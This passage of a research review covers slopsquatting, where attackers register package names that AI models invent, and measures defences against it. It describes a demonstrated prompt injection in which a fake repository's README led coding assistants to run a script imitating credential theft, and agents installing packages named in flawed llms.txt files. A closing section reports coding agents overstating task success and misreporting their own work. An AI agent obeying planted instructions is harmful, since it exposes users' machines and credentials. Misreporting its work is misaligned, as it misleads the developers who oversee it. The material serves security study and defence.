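Djire and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models for a list of packages instead of searching their code. They tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for many people to run on their own computers. The mention rates were still high:

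| Language | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.1% | 35.6% |
| JavaScript | 7.6% | 40.4% |
| Ruby | 24.2% | 53.9% |
| Rust | 18.5% | 63.1% |

In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model's overall rate of naming nonexistent packages was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Rust and Ruby have smaller collections of packages than JavaScript, and models have probably seen less code that uses them. Djire and colleagues also put made-up package names into the prompts. Rates rose by up to 45 percentage points and reached 80.9% to 95.2% in Ruby.

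People who run models locally often use quantized versions, which store the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. *Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects commands for installing Go packages, using five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model. Storing the numbers in 8 bits usually had little effect on how often the models named nonexistent packages. For the smallest model, the rate on Stack Overflow tasks rose from 40.60% to 43.04%. Storing them in 4 bits was usually much worse. On a set of basic programming tasks, the smallest model's rate rose from 53.58% to 98.78%. One striking exception was a 7-billion-parameter model, whose rate on Stack Overflow tasks fell from 34.00% to 10.21%. The paper does not explain this drop.

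These rates are rough. Go packages have names that look like web addresses, and Haque and colleagues counted a package as real if its address responded. They acknowledge that Go can sometimes download a package whose address does not respond, so the names they counted as invented may include some real ones. They also include file paths and other strings that are not package names. A badly compressed model may have stopped writing valid commands, which is a fault but leaves an attacker few package names to register.

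Switching to a larger model from the same family does not always help. When Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly failed Raj and Sahu's check, they passed the prompt to Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases. The two models often produced the same names. However, 105 of the 300 original prompts were deliberately misleading, and some asked for a nonexistent package by name, so 71 of 85 is not the failure rate to expect in ordinary work.

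### What the tests leave out

Churilov tested models from before May 2026, and not all of them were the strongest available even then. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are smaller, cheaper models, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. The two Claude models ran without extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before answering. More capable models have come out since, and they could name nonexistent packages at quite different rates.

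The prompts are also old. Spracklen and colleagues published them before the newer models were trained, so some may have been in the training data, which would make the measured rates too low. The packages in them have also had more time to appear in tutorials and other people's code. A developer who asks about a library released last month may get more invented package names than these tests suggest. On the other hand, the model-written prompts cover many obscure packages, and ordinary requests might produce fewer invented names.

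The largest omission in these studies is that they did not test agents. Their models answered from memory, but an agent can search the web, look a name up in the registry or try to install it. The agent runs that Shan and colleagues examined include failed imports, but their total for missing names combines packages with functions and other symbols.

Park's *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report by the security company Trend Micro, compares coding agents with models that have no agent tools. Park gave the models 100 web-development tasks, then took the ten that produced the most invented packages and ran them by hand in three coding agents. Claude Code and Codex CLI invented roughly half as many packages as the models alone. Cursor, which Park had connected to web search and up-to-date documentation, invented even fewer, but still some.

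Ten tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and because the worst ones were chosen, some improvement was likely on any second attempt. Several of the tasks also asked for libraries that do not exist. One told the agent to use "WaveSocket (released 2024-10)" and three other fictional libraries, and Codex CLI put all four in its list of requirements. The agent failed to check the user's claim, but this is little evidence of how often an agent invents a name unprompted. Park's method also appears to confuse import names with package names, since it lists `opentelemetry` as an invention, although Python code imports the OpenTelemetry monitoring tools under that name.

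Claude Code made at least one of the errors itself. When asked for a web service with monitoring, it listed an add-on to connect OpenTelemetry to the web framework Litestar. The name followed the pattern of OpenTelemetry's real add-ons, but PyPI had no such package.

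## Slopsquatting, the registration of invented package names by attackers

When a model invents a package name, installation usually fails. But anyone can publish a package under an unclaimed name. If an attacker has done so, the installation succeeds and puts the attacker's code on the user's machine. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, documented this kind of attack in 2023. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) traces the name "slopsquatting" to an April 2025 conversation with Seth Larson, who works on the security of Python. It combines "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "squatting", the practice of registering a name because other people will look for it.

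### From an invented name to running code

The attacker asks one or more models ordinary programming questions, notes which packages in the answers don't exist, and publishes a malicious package under one of those names. Later, an unrelated developer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. Packages can run a script during installation, so the malicious code may start before the developer uses the package. According to Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, such scripts generally collect the passwords and access keys stored on the machine and send them to the attacker.

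Slopsquatting costs very little. Publishing on PyPI or npm is free, and Churilov notes that neither registry reviews a first upload. Churilov collected nearly 200,000 answers for about $1,160 in model fees, and an attacker looking for a handful of names would need far fewer. The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly, which they do often enough to make some names worth registering.

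Typosquatting is an older attack that relies on typing errors. In 2017, an attacker published `crossenv` on npm to catch people who wanted the popular package `cross-env`. npm now refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones. That rule is less useful against slopsquatting, because many invented names don't closely resemble any real package.

Dependency confusion exploits the private packages that companies write for internal use. An attacker who learns the name of one publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, typically with a higher version number. The company's package manager may then install the public one, even though the developer used the correct name. Alex Birsan, who made the technique widely known in 2021, had to investigate each company separately, and Nesbitt points out that this scales poorly. In slopsquatting, a single invented name can reach anyone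 whose model repeats it.

It can be hard to tell slopsquatting from typosquatting. Many of the invented names that the models Churilov tested have in common are nearly identical to real package names, so whoever registers one could be expecting a model to suggest it or a person to mistype the real name.

### When an agent does the installing

A developer who copies an install command from a chatbot at least sees the package name, but this is weak protection. npm's companion tool npx, which downloads and runs a package in one step, asks for confirmation before installing anything new. Eriksen observes in *npx Confusion* that this prompt doesn't help users tell malware from a legitimate tool, and that most people accept it. Users who have allowed an agent to install packages without asking don't get a prompt at all.

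Registration also removes the error message that would normally alert the agent to its mistake. Suppose the web shop's agent invents a package for sending login emails. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the agent looks for something else. Once an attacker has registered it, the same command succeeds, and the agent may then truthfully report that it installed the package.

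Agents also read what they download, so an attacker can include instructions for the agent to run a command, a technique known as prompt injection, instead of using an install script. But an agent can look up a package name before downloading the package, as Park notes Claude Code can. Whether it does depends on the model, the program around it and even the wording of the request.

### Demonstrations

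The best-known demonstration involved `huggingface-cli`, a Python package that models kept recommending although it did not exist on PyPI. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado describes uploading an empty package under that name and a second one with a nonsense name. Automated scanners download almost every new package, so the nonsense package's downloads gave an estimate of how many of the first package's downloads came from scanners. In three months, `huggingface-cli` had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. The README of a research project at Alibaba also included instructions to install it.

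It is much less clear how many of those downloads were due to models. `huggingface-cli` was a real command from the AI company Hugging Face, which users got by installing the `huggingface_hub` package. A person could easily have assumed that the package had the same name as the command, and comparing downloads with those of the nonsense package doesn't distinguish such people from users of AI. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says it is unclear whether they resulted from generated code.

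*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, published in July 2026, extends the idea to code repositories under the name HalluSquatting. When models had to supply the owner of a recently popular GitHub project, 27% of their answers named a nonexistent owner, whose username an attacker could have registered. The researchers registered one such username, which appeared in a wrong address for a project that makes Apple's AirPods work with other devices. Five of the six models they queried directly gave this address in 76% to 87% of their answers.

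In the fake repository they put a script that imitated the theft of access keys and a README that told agents to run it. They then asked six coding assistants, 20 times each, to download the project by name:

| Assistant | Downloaded the fake repository | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 20 | 13 |
| Cline | 11 | 9 |
| Copilot Chat | 7 | 7 |
| Cursor CLI | 17 | 6 |
| Cursor | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4 |

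In a separate experiment with Cursor CLI, the agent found the right repository in 93.4% of runs when it searched the web first, and got it wrong in 99.1% of runs when it did not. It skipped the search about a third of the time. Small changes in the prompt's wording could determine whether a model searched. When asked to "clone" the AirPods project, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. When asked to print a command for cloning it, Gemini searched in 10% and Claude in 80%.

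These rates apply to new, popular projects. For five well-known projects from 2018 or earlier, the models named the wrong owner in only 0.9% of answers. A user who pastes in the full address is not exposed to this risk.

Another demonstration, from August 2026, reached the computers of real companies. Many websites now have a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models and agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined 8,265 such files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, the files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of them and published packages that contacted the researchers when installed. A Fortune 500 company's system installed one in less than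 an hour, and a few dozen more installations followed. The agents involved included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

These agents followed errors in a company's own documentation rather than inventing package names, so a model that never invented one would still be vulnerable to this. Some of the wrong names may have come from a model that helped write the documentation, but TechRadar also lists human error, copying mistakes and packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned.

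The share of affected sites, about 2%, may not hold for the web as a whole. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) finds that a plugin produced two thirds of the 584,107 llms.txt files it covers. These automatically generated lists of web pages probably contain fewer installation commands than large companies' technical documentation.

### Accidental spread

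Documentation contained wrong package names before llms.txt existed. In July 2025, Eriksen followed the official instructions for MikroORM, a database library, and got an error because they referred to a package that had never existed. Eriksen then began searching npm, and later GitHub, for other commands that referred to missing packages.

One name that came up repeatedly, `react-codeshift`, sounds like a tool for updating code that uses React, a popular library for building web pages. It appears to blend the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced it to an October 2025 commit that added 47 model-written "skills", which are instruction files that agents load for particular kinds of task. Other people copied the whole repository about 100 times, one user put the file into more than 30 projects, and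 someone translated it into Japanese. The name was in 237 repositories by January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered it with an empty package.

Once a name is in an instruction file, no model has to invent it again. A newer model that would never have made up `react-codeshift` may still run the command because the instruction file includes it.

The copying led to very little use, however. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for mirrors and scanners, and then one to four a day for the next five days. Unused packages usually drop to zero after the first day, so Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents. That is plausible, but there were only 12 later downloads, and the statistics can't distinguish an agent from a person following the same instructions. This was an accident rather than an attack, since nobody planted the name or exploited it.

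### Suspected attacks

Showing that a malicious package is a case of slopsquatting requires evidence that the attacker chose its name because models invent it. Reading the package's code can establish that it is malware, but it rarely reveals why the attacker chose the name.

The npm package `unused-imports` is a plausible case of slopsquatting. It was malware, and npm has since blocked it. The real tool is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, and a model could easily drop the prefix, but so could a person. The malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, though old projects that list it may be reinstalling it automatically. Durnas calls it potentially intentional slopsquatting and acknowledges that the attacker's intent can't be proved.

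OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, describes another package as a case of attackers exploiting an invented name. The package had 168,000 downloads and remained on npm even though people had reported it. The download count alone doesn't show how many installations came from models or how the attacker found the name.

Churilov also found that after the models produced their answers in April 2026, someone published malware on npm under one of the invented names, and npm removed it. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the study began, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI.

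Those 23 cases have several possible explanations. Attackers may have predicted which names models would invent, or they may have been typosquatting and chosen names that models also get wrong. The models may have learned the names from web pages that mentioned the malicious packages. Some of the packages may not have been meant to cause harm. OpenSourceMalware reports that between October 2024 and January 2025, 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, the database that Churilov used, came from researchers seeking bug bounties.

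### What happened when a list of names leaked

Churilov also measured how often people register invented names. This was possible because the list of names that all five models had invented accidentally became public on April 30, 2026, and stayed online until November 7. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

Over those six months or so, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. The rate was about 1% for both published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). For the main test, Churilov compared published names with unpublished names that four of the five models had invented, and matched the two groups by name length and by how often the models used the names. People had registered none of the 87 published names in this comparison and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

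This experiment could have missed a large effect. With groups of this size, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the actual result excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but an increase of two points would still triple a rate of 1%. If the true rate for published names were 3%, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names. The 2.5-point limit also depends on just two registrations in the comparison group. Without them, the same calculation would give a limit of about 4.2 points.

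Other features of the experiment would also have made an effect harder to see. Few people may have noticed the list. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and one outsider made a public copy of the repository. Many of the names were also unavailable to attackers. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed the original list of 139 names and judged that outsiders could register only 53.

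It is also unclear how many of the 25 registrations were attacks. One contained malware, two were empty placeholders, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so the number of malicious packages could be anywhere from one to 23.

### Whether the threat is overstated

The strongest evidence that people overstate the threat is that almost nobody has registered the names most useful to attackers. Names that five models from four companies all invent should be especially valuable, and anyone can find them by questioning the models, even without a leaked list. Yet in six months people registered only one of the 104 names, and that package was empty. Even if more than half of the names were unavailable, this suggests that few attackers were looking for them. Attackers have other options, such as taking over a package that thousands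 of projects already use.

Many other invented names are useless to attackers. Lanyado found that invented names for .NET packages often began with prefixes reserved for companies such as Microsoft and Google, and that many invented Go packages pointed to domains or usernames that already had owners. Much of the alarm comes from companies that sell protection, including Aikido, which employs both Durnas and Eriksen.

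The main argument that the threat is growing is that agents can install software without a person reading the name and can fetch much more than packages. HalluSquatting also tested personal-assistant agents such as OpenClaw by asking them to install skills by name. The attacks succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the agent and the type of attack.

Attackers may also register web addresses that models invent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two models 685,339 questions about 913 brands and found about 250,000 unregistered domains in the answers. It then watched for registrations, and reports that attackers took some of these domains 18 to 51 days after its system had predicted them. This doesn't show that the attackers got the names from a model. Criminals have long registered plausible variations on brand names, and some matches would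 occur by chance among 250,000 domains. A better test would compare how often attackers register the suggested domains with how often they register equally plausible ones that the models had not suggested.

The demonstrations are good evidence that the attack works, and the registration data suggest that attackers rarely used it in mid-2026. The low number of registrations is only mildly reassuring, because attackers could register many more names within days. The count of confirmed attacks is probably too low, since a successful attack would usually be recorded as ordinary malware.

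## Keeping invented packages out of a project

Some defences aim to make the model invent fewer package names. Others act at installation, to keep a bad name out of the project or limit the harm it does there. Researchers have measured how well several of the model defences work, mostly on small open models. Most installation checks are supported by reasoning about how they work rather than by measurements.

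### Allowing only registered names

A registry's list of names is finite, so a program can consult it while the model is still writing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a tool that does this without retraining the model:

1. A parser follows the model's output and waits for a line of code that begins with `pip install`. Everywhere else, the model writes freely.
2. After such a command, the tool keeps track of the package name written so far. It does this with an automaton, a map of all registered names in which each state stands for a partial name and each arrow for a character that can follow.
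3. Before the model picks its next token, the tool finds the set A(s) of tokens that could still lead from the current state s to a registered name. The name may end only if it is already complete.
4. The tool sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it.

If ℓ(v) is the model's score for token v, the probability of v is proportional to exp(ℓ(v)) when v is in A(s), and zero otherwise.

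A model might start to write `google-protobuf` because Python code imports `google.protobuf`, but the package's real name is `protobuf`. Suppose the registry held only `protobuf` and `google-auth`. Once the model had written `google-`, it could only continue to `google-auth`, a real package that handles logins to Google services. The full registry allows many more continuations, but the model can still end up at a real package unrelated to the task.

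On five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of invented packages fell to zero from between 3.3% and 8.4%. The design guarantees this result if the list is correct and the parser recognises every install command. Answers took 7% to 28% longer. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, did not change, as expected, because the tool intervenes only after an install command. The evaluation checked whether the packages existed but not whether they suited the task, which would have been more informative.

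PackMonitor covers install commands in chat answers. Its developers have not tested it on requirements files, which list a project's packages, or on coding agents. It also needs control over the model's token scores, which users of commercial models generally don't have, so the provider would have to build it in.

### Retrieval and decoding methods

Retrieval searches a list of real packages for ones that fit the request and adds them to the prompt. Djire and colleagues compared it with six other methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. They used their eight small open models, which come from the Gemma, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The table gives the share of recommended packages that did not exist, averaged over the eight models, for four of the methods:

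| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| DoLa | 32.3% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% |

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. In self-refinement, the model reviews and revises its own answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and DoLa, a contrastive decoding method, favours tokens that the late layers rate much higher than the early ones, on the theory that factual knowledge has more influence in the late layers.

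In Python, retrieval roughly halved the rate of invented packages, from 22.2% to 11.5%, while DoLa raised it to 32.3%. The 11.5% and 32.3% figures match averages that count every model equally, and the 22.2% starting rate is calculated the same way. The paper also gives a starting rate of 24.7%, which pools all packages and so isn't directly comparable.

DoLa's poor average comes from the two DeepSeek models, whose Python rates reached 87.3% and 79.2%. For the other six, the average fell from 21.6% to 15.3%. DoLa seems to help some models and hurt others, so it is worth testing on a particular model before using it.

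Retrieval made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. The smallest Gemma model went from 33.7% to 60.9%. This is an odd effect for a list of real packages to have, and Djire and colleagues suggest checking the npm index or the retrieval settings.

In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported better results from a refinement of DoLa that learns when to compare the layers. In the later comparison by Djire and colleagues, this method averaged 27.6% for Python, worse than no defence. That may not be a fair test of the method, because Djire and colleagues appear to have replaced the learned rule with a fixed threshold on the model's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues found that simple confidence thresholds did worse than the learned rule on a set of reasoning questions.

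The more elaborate decoding methods also introduced syntax errors when the models wrote whole programs. One of them, Nudging, lets a second model supply a token when the first is unsure. With the larger DeepSeek model, 29% of the Rust programs it produced had syntax errors. Greedy decoding caused almost none in six of the models. It also had the best balance between avoiding invented packages and recommending useful ones. Djire and colleagues left retrieval out of the programming test, so its effect on code quality is unknown.

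When the prompt asked for a made-up package, retrieval had mixed results. Averaged over the eight models, it cut the rate of invented packages from 73.3% to 37.7% in Python and from 76.2% to 57.8% in JavaScript. In Ruby the rate only fell from 86.3% to 78.3%, and in Rust it rose from 57.1% to 63.3%. Either retrieval or self-refinement still had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. The other methods only adjust the model's own predictions, and a fake name in the prompt makes the model more likely to predict that name.

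### Changing the model itself

The simplest way to change a model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on answers without invented packages. This can make the model worse at writing code. For one DeepSeek model, fine-tuning cut the share of packages that were invented from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the PackMonitor paper reports that the model's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

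Model editing makes a smaller change. Liu, Zhao and colleagues' method, BOUND, first looks for the parts of the model that most affect how likely it is to produce invented package names rather than real ones. It then adds a small set of extra weights to the top five parts and trains only those weights. The training rewards real names, penalises invented ones and discourages other changes in behaviour.

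Researchers tested three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on hundreds of prompts that had often produced invented package names. After the models were trained on 50 other prompts, the average share of invented packages fell from 44.2% to 15.3% when they listed packages. The share fell less in more practical tasks, from 33.4% to 22.0% in install commands and from 26.2% to 22.8% in generated code. Scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, mostly changed by less than two percentage points.

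A low rate of invented packages can also mean that a model has stopped recommending packages. In the same study, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 eliminated both invented and real package names from its install commands.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) uses unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular outputs. The model answers programming requests, and the method looks up each package named in the answers. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the original model would write. An early version trained only on the package names, and the model's coding ability dropped sharply. When a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewrites the request and the process continues.

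The share of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in a 7-billion-parameter model, and average scores on coding tests rose slightly. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but coding scores dropped by about four points. These results look better than BOUND's, but the test was easier. It used 40 prompts, two rewordings of each of the 20 training prompts, so the results show that the effect survives rephrasing but provide little evidence about new tasks.

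### When an attacker has registered the name

All these methods rely on registered names being legitimate. If an attacker registers an invented name before the unlearning starts, the training will make the model more likely to suggest that name, not less. Spracklen and colleagues note that nothing in the process would reveal this, and they recommend training on a copy of the registry that someone has audited for such names. PackMonitor would allow the name once its list was updated, and retrieval could put the attacker's package into the prompt.

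BOUND is partly protected because it counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. An attacker who studies the finished model and then registers the names it invents is too late to affect the labels. But different models invent many of the same names, so an attacker could have collected them from an earlier model and registered them before the cutoff. The rule also labels every legitimate package first released after the cutoff as invented.

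Developers are usually advised to check that a package exists before installing it. This check has the same weakness, because it passes once an attacker has registered the invented name. If nobody has registered the name, the installation would fail anyway, but checking early can still keep the name out of a requirements file or README, where it might remain until an attacker registers it.

Checking that a package exists also lets through real packages that are the wrong ones. A model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may suggest `tabula`, when the right package is `tabula-py`. In *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, the developer Tim Schipper (2026) looked up `tabula` on PyPI and found an unrelated program for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. Similarly, `haystack` is a tool for searching a program's memory, while the well-known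 framework for building AI applications is `haystack-ai`.

Existence checks can also flag legitimate packages and accept words that were never meant as package names. Schipper checked a tiny sample of 34 package names, taken from the install commands his own agents had proposed in a month. The only one missing from the registries was a private package he had written himself. An early version of his script also picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from the agents' prose, and all three were registered packages.

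### Judging a package by its record

A second check can use a package's registry data. Raj and Sahu built one for people who run models locally. Their program looks up each name on PyPI and rejects any that are missing. A classifier then examines the rest. It uses eight features of the name, such as length and similarity to popular packages, and two features from the registry, which are the number of maintainers and whether there is a link to GitHub.

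The reported F1 scores range from 0.83 to 1.00. F1 combines the share of flagged packages that are bad with the share of bad packages that the classifier flags, and 1 is perfect. No separate rates are reported for false alarms and missed packages. The scores are very uncertain because each test set contained only 2 to 12 bad examples. With two bad examples, the confidence interval runs from 0 to 1.

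A simple rule that used only the two registry features did slightly better than the classifier, with an average F1 of 0.99 against 0.98. The rule is easy for developers to use, but also easy for attackers to evade, since they can add a GitHub link in a minute. Raj and Sahu did not test packages with faked details. They warn that PyPI's public interface usually hides the maintainers, which makes the most important feature unreliable. They also warn that the classifier may flag new legitimate packages for months.

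The full system, which includes retries and a larger fallback model, ended with no flagged packages for 76% of the 300 prompts, many of which were deliberately misleading. On 20 ordinary data-engineering tasks, the first model never ran out of retries, so false alarms may be rare in routine work.

Raj and Sahu suggest package age as a future feature, and download counts are another candidate. An age rule that rejects only recent packages would miss `tabula`, and a download threshold would miss a wrong name that many people install. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) note in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that the deprecated package `sklearn` still has 1.7 million downloads a month from people who want `scikit-learn`.

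### Controlling what gets installed

Agents don't reliably make these checks themselves. Bagmar and Saraf tested four coding tools with seven models by asking them to set up projects whose documentation contained bad installation instructions. The agents nearly always corrected obvious misspellings, but they often missed plausible variants such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` and rarely objected to an untrusted source. The same model could catch an attack in one tool and install the package in another.

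None of the four tools automatically checked the registry before installing. Telling the agent to be careful helped only with the kind of problem the instruction mentioned. A fixed program that checked the name, source and version before installation prevented most of the failures. This is good evidence for putting the check outside the model, although the bad names came from documentation and the model did not invent them.

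An allow-list is stricter, since it permits only packages that someone has approved. It blocks an invented name whether or not an attacker has registered it. It doesn't block a package that was approved by mistake or became malicious after approval. If the agent can edit the list, it can add a name it invented.

A private mirror is a company's own copy of a registry. A mirror that holds only approved packages works like an allow-list, but a mirror that automatically fetches whatever a user requests will fetch the attacker's package too. The company must also block other sources, because an install command can name an additional registry. Bagmar and Saraf found the option for adding a registry in more than 5,500 README files.

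Lockfiles record the exact version of each package, usually with a fingerprint of its contents, so that later installations get the same files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstrated attack in which a script requested a package without specifying a version. The package was harmless or missing when people reviewed the script, but the attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the unchanged script would install it. A lockfile prevents that substitution, but if the first installation was malicious, later ones will get the same malware.

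Waiting periods hold back new releases until they reach a set age, such as a week. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that Dependabot, which proposes package updates, and package managers including npm, pnpm and uv introduced them in 2025 and 2026 to slow the spread of malicious releases. The delay gives researchers and registries time to find malware. It works less well against an attacker who registers an invented name and waits until the period ends. Waiting periods also delay security fixes, and a tool that only handles updates doesn't cover a package that an agent adds for the first time.

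An isolated install runs in a container or virtual machine without passwords or access keys, and ideally with little network access. This limits what an installation script can steal. It doesn't make the package safe to use later where those credentials are available.

The arguments for these last five controls are sound but limited, because they don't measure how many slopsquatting attacks each control would stop.

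### One request, several checks

Suppose the owner of the web shop asks the agent to read tables from suppliers' PDF invoices, and the agent proposes `pip install tabula`. The package passes the existence check, and a waiting period wouldn't block it either, since its last release was in 2012. Raj and Sahu's classifier gave `tabula` a 57% chance of being fake, which would be just enough to stop the request.

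If the owner doesn't use the classifier, an allow-list without `tabula` on it would stop the request, and a reviewer could see from the description that the package formats text. Without an allow-list, the installation succeeds and the lockfile records the wrong package. Isolation makes little difference because the package is not known to be harmful. The mistake will probably become apparent when the agent runs its code, since a text formatter is unlikely to have a function for reading PDFs.

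Suppose the agent proposes an invented name that an attacker registered three days ago, with a convincing description and a GitHub link. The package passes the existence check and may well pass the classifier too. A seven-day waiting period stops the installation for now. If the attacker registered the name two months ago and nobody reported it, only the allow-list, or a mirror limited to approved packages, still blocks it.

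Without either, isolation can keep the installation script from reading the owner's passwords, but the malicious package still becomes part of the project. If the attacker has copied a working PDF library, the agent's tests may all pass, and the malicious code will run again on the shop's server, which has access to the customer database.

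## False accounts of work the agent has done

A program can look up a package name in a registry almost instantly, but checking a statement such as "the login works and all tests pass" takes longer because someone has to compare it with the record of the session. Yang and colleagues did this for several hundred work reports and described in detail what agents get wrong about their own work.

### What agents misreport

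The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection from developers who had agreed to log their agents' activity. For each claim that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded, Yang and colleagues returned to the report where it first appeared and compared it with the user's request, the agent's commands and the output. They noted what contradicted the claim or what was missing to support it. The records were clear enough to classify 339 claims:

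| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | An agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised complete results, but the web page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | An agent listed a chart button among seven places with a new tooltip, but had only imported the tooltip code there |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | An agent claimed that a tool prints no closing message in a trial run, but the user had a trial run that showed one |
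| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | An agent edited a list on the settings page and reported the change as one to a different part of the interface |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

Most overstatements of success involved real work. In the largest group, with 110 claims, the agent had left out part of the task. One agent had to update a pull request from an outside contributor. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to the main one, so the pull request hadn't changed. In another 71 claims, the new behaviour was missing under some condition that the agent had promised to cover. In 56, the agent treated an edit or a limited test as proof that the whole feature worked.

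These shares cover only claims that a user noticed and an agent conceded. They may exaggerate the proportion of claims that overstated success, because users quickly discover that a feature is broken when they try it, but may not notice a wrong explanation of an old bug for a long time.

### Real results from the wrong version

In one case, an agent was repairing a release workflow, the automated steps that publish a new version of the software. It pushed a fix to a branch, a separate line of development, and reported that the fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. A merge includes only the commits on the branch at that moment, so the fix was on the expected branch but not in the merged code. A developer who believed the report could have published a release with the old fault still in it.

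The "deployed and healthy" report about a live service had a similar problem. The agent had just pushed a fix, but the health check had tested an older commit. The result was accurate for that commit, and its only sign of the mismatch was the commit identifier, which the agent apparently didn't compare with that of its own fix.

To find these errors, the reader has to check which version each result belongs to. They are hard to find by checking only whether the agent did the work, because it did push both fixes.

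### How often it happens, and what it costs

Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample because disputed claims can't show how common the problem is. They took one report per session and had 435 reports about work after exclusions. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

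The rate per claim is lower. The accuracy scores Yang and colleagues published for their automated detector imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 test claims were unfaithful. A typical affected report therefore contains mostly supported claims, which may make the unfaithful ones easier to miss.

The 37% could be too low, because the researchers left some claims unresolved and may have overlooked others. They also gave equal weight to a wrong file count and a deployment that never happened, so 37% isn't the share of reports that would cause serious trouble. Developers who publish their sessions may also not be typical.

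Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times leave out the pauses before a user's next message, so they don't measure how long a person spent on the problem. They also include time the agent spent finishing work it had omitted, which would have been necessary even after an honest report.

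Yang and colleagues classed 40% of user messages in these conversations as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in other sessions. The figure was still 31% after they removed each user's first complaint. Some of the dissatisfaction was probably with software that didn't work, which a more accurate report would not have fixed.

### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues studied a wider range of problems in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They counted a misalignment episode whenever a developer's messages showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. A language model found candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded those without enough evidence in the conversation, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

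Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. Only violations of a developer's explicit constraints (38.33%) and misreadings of the developer's intent (26.95%) were more common. In more than a quarter of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint. For instance, it might report that a required condition was met when it wasn't.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell while the share of them involving inaccurate reports rose, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more frequent. For example, if episodes per message halved and the share involving inaccurate reports rose from 20% to 25%, the number of those episodes per message would fall by more than a third.

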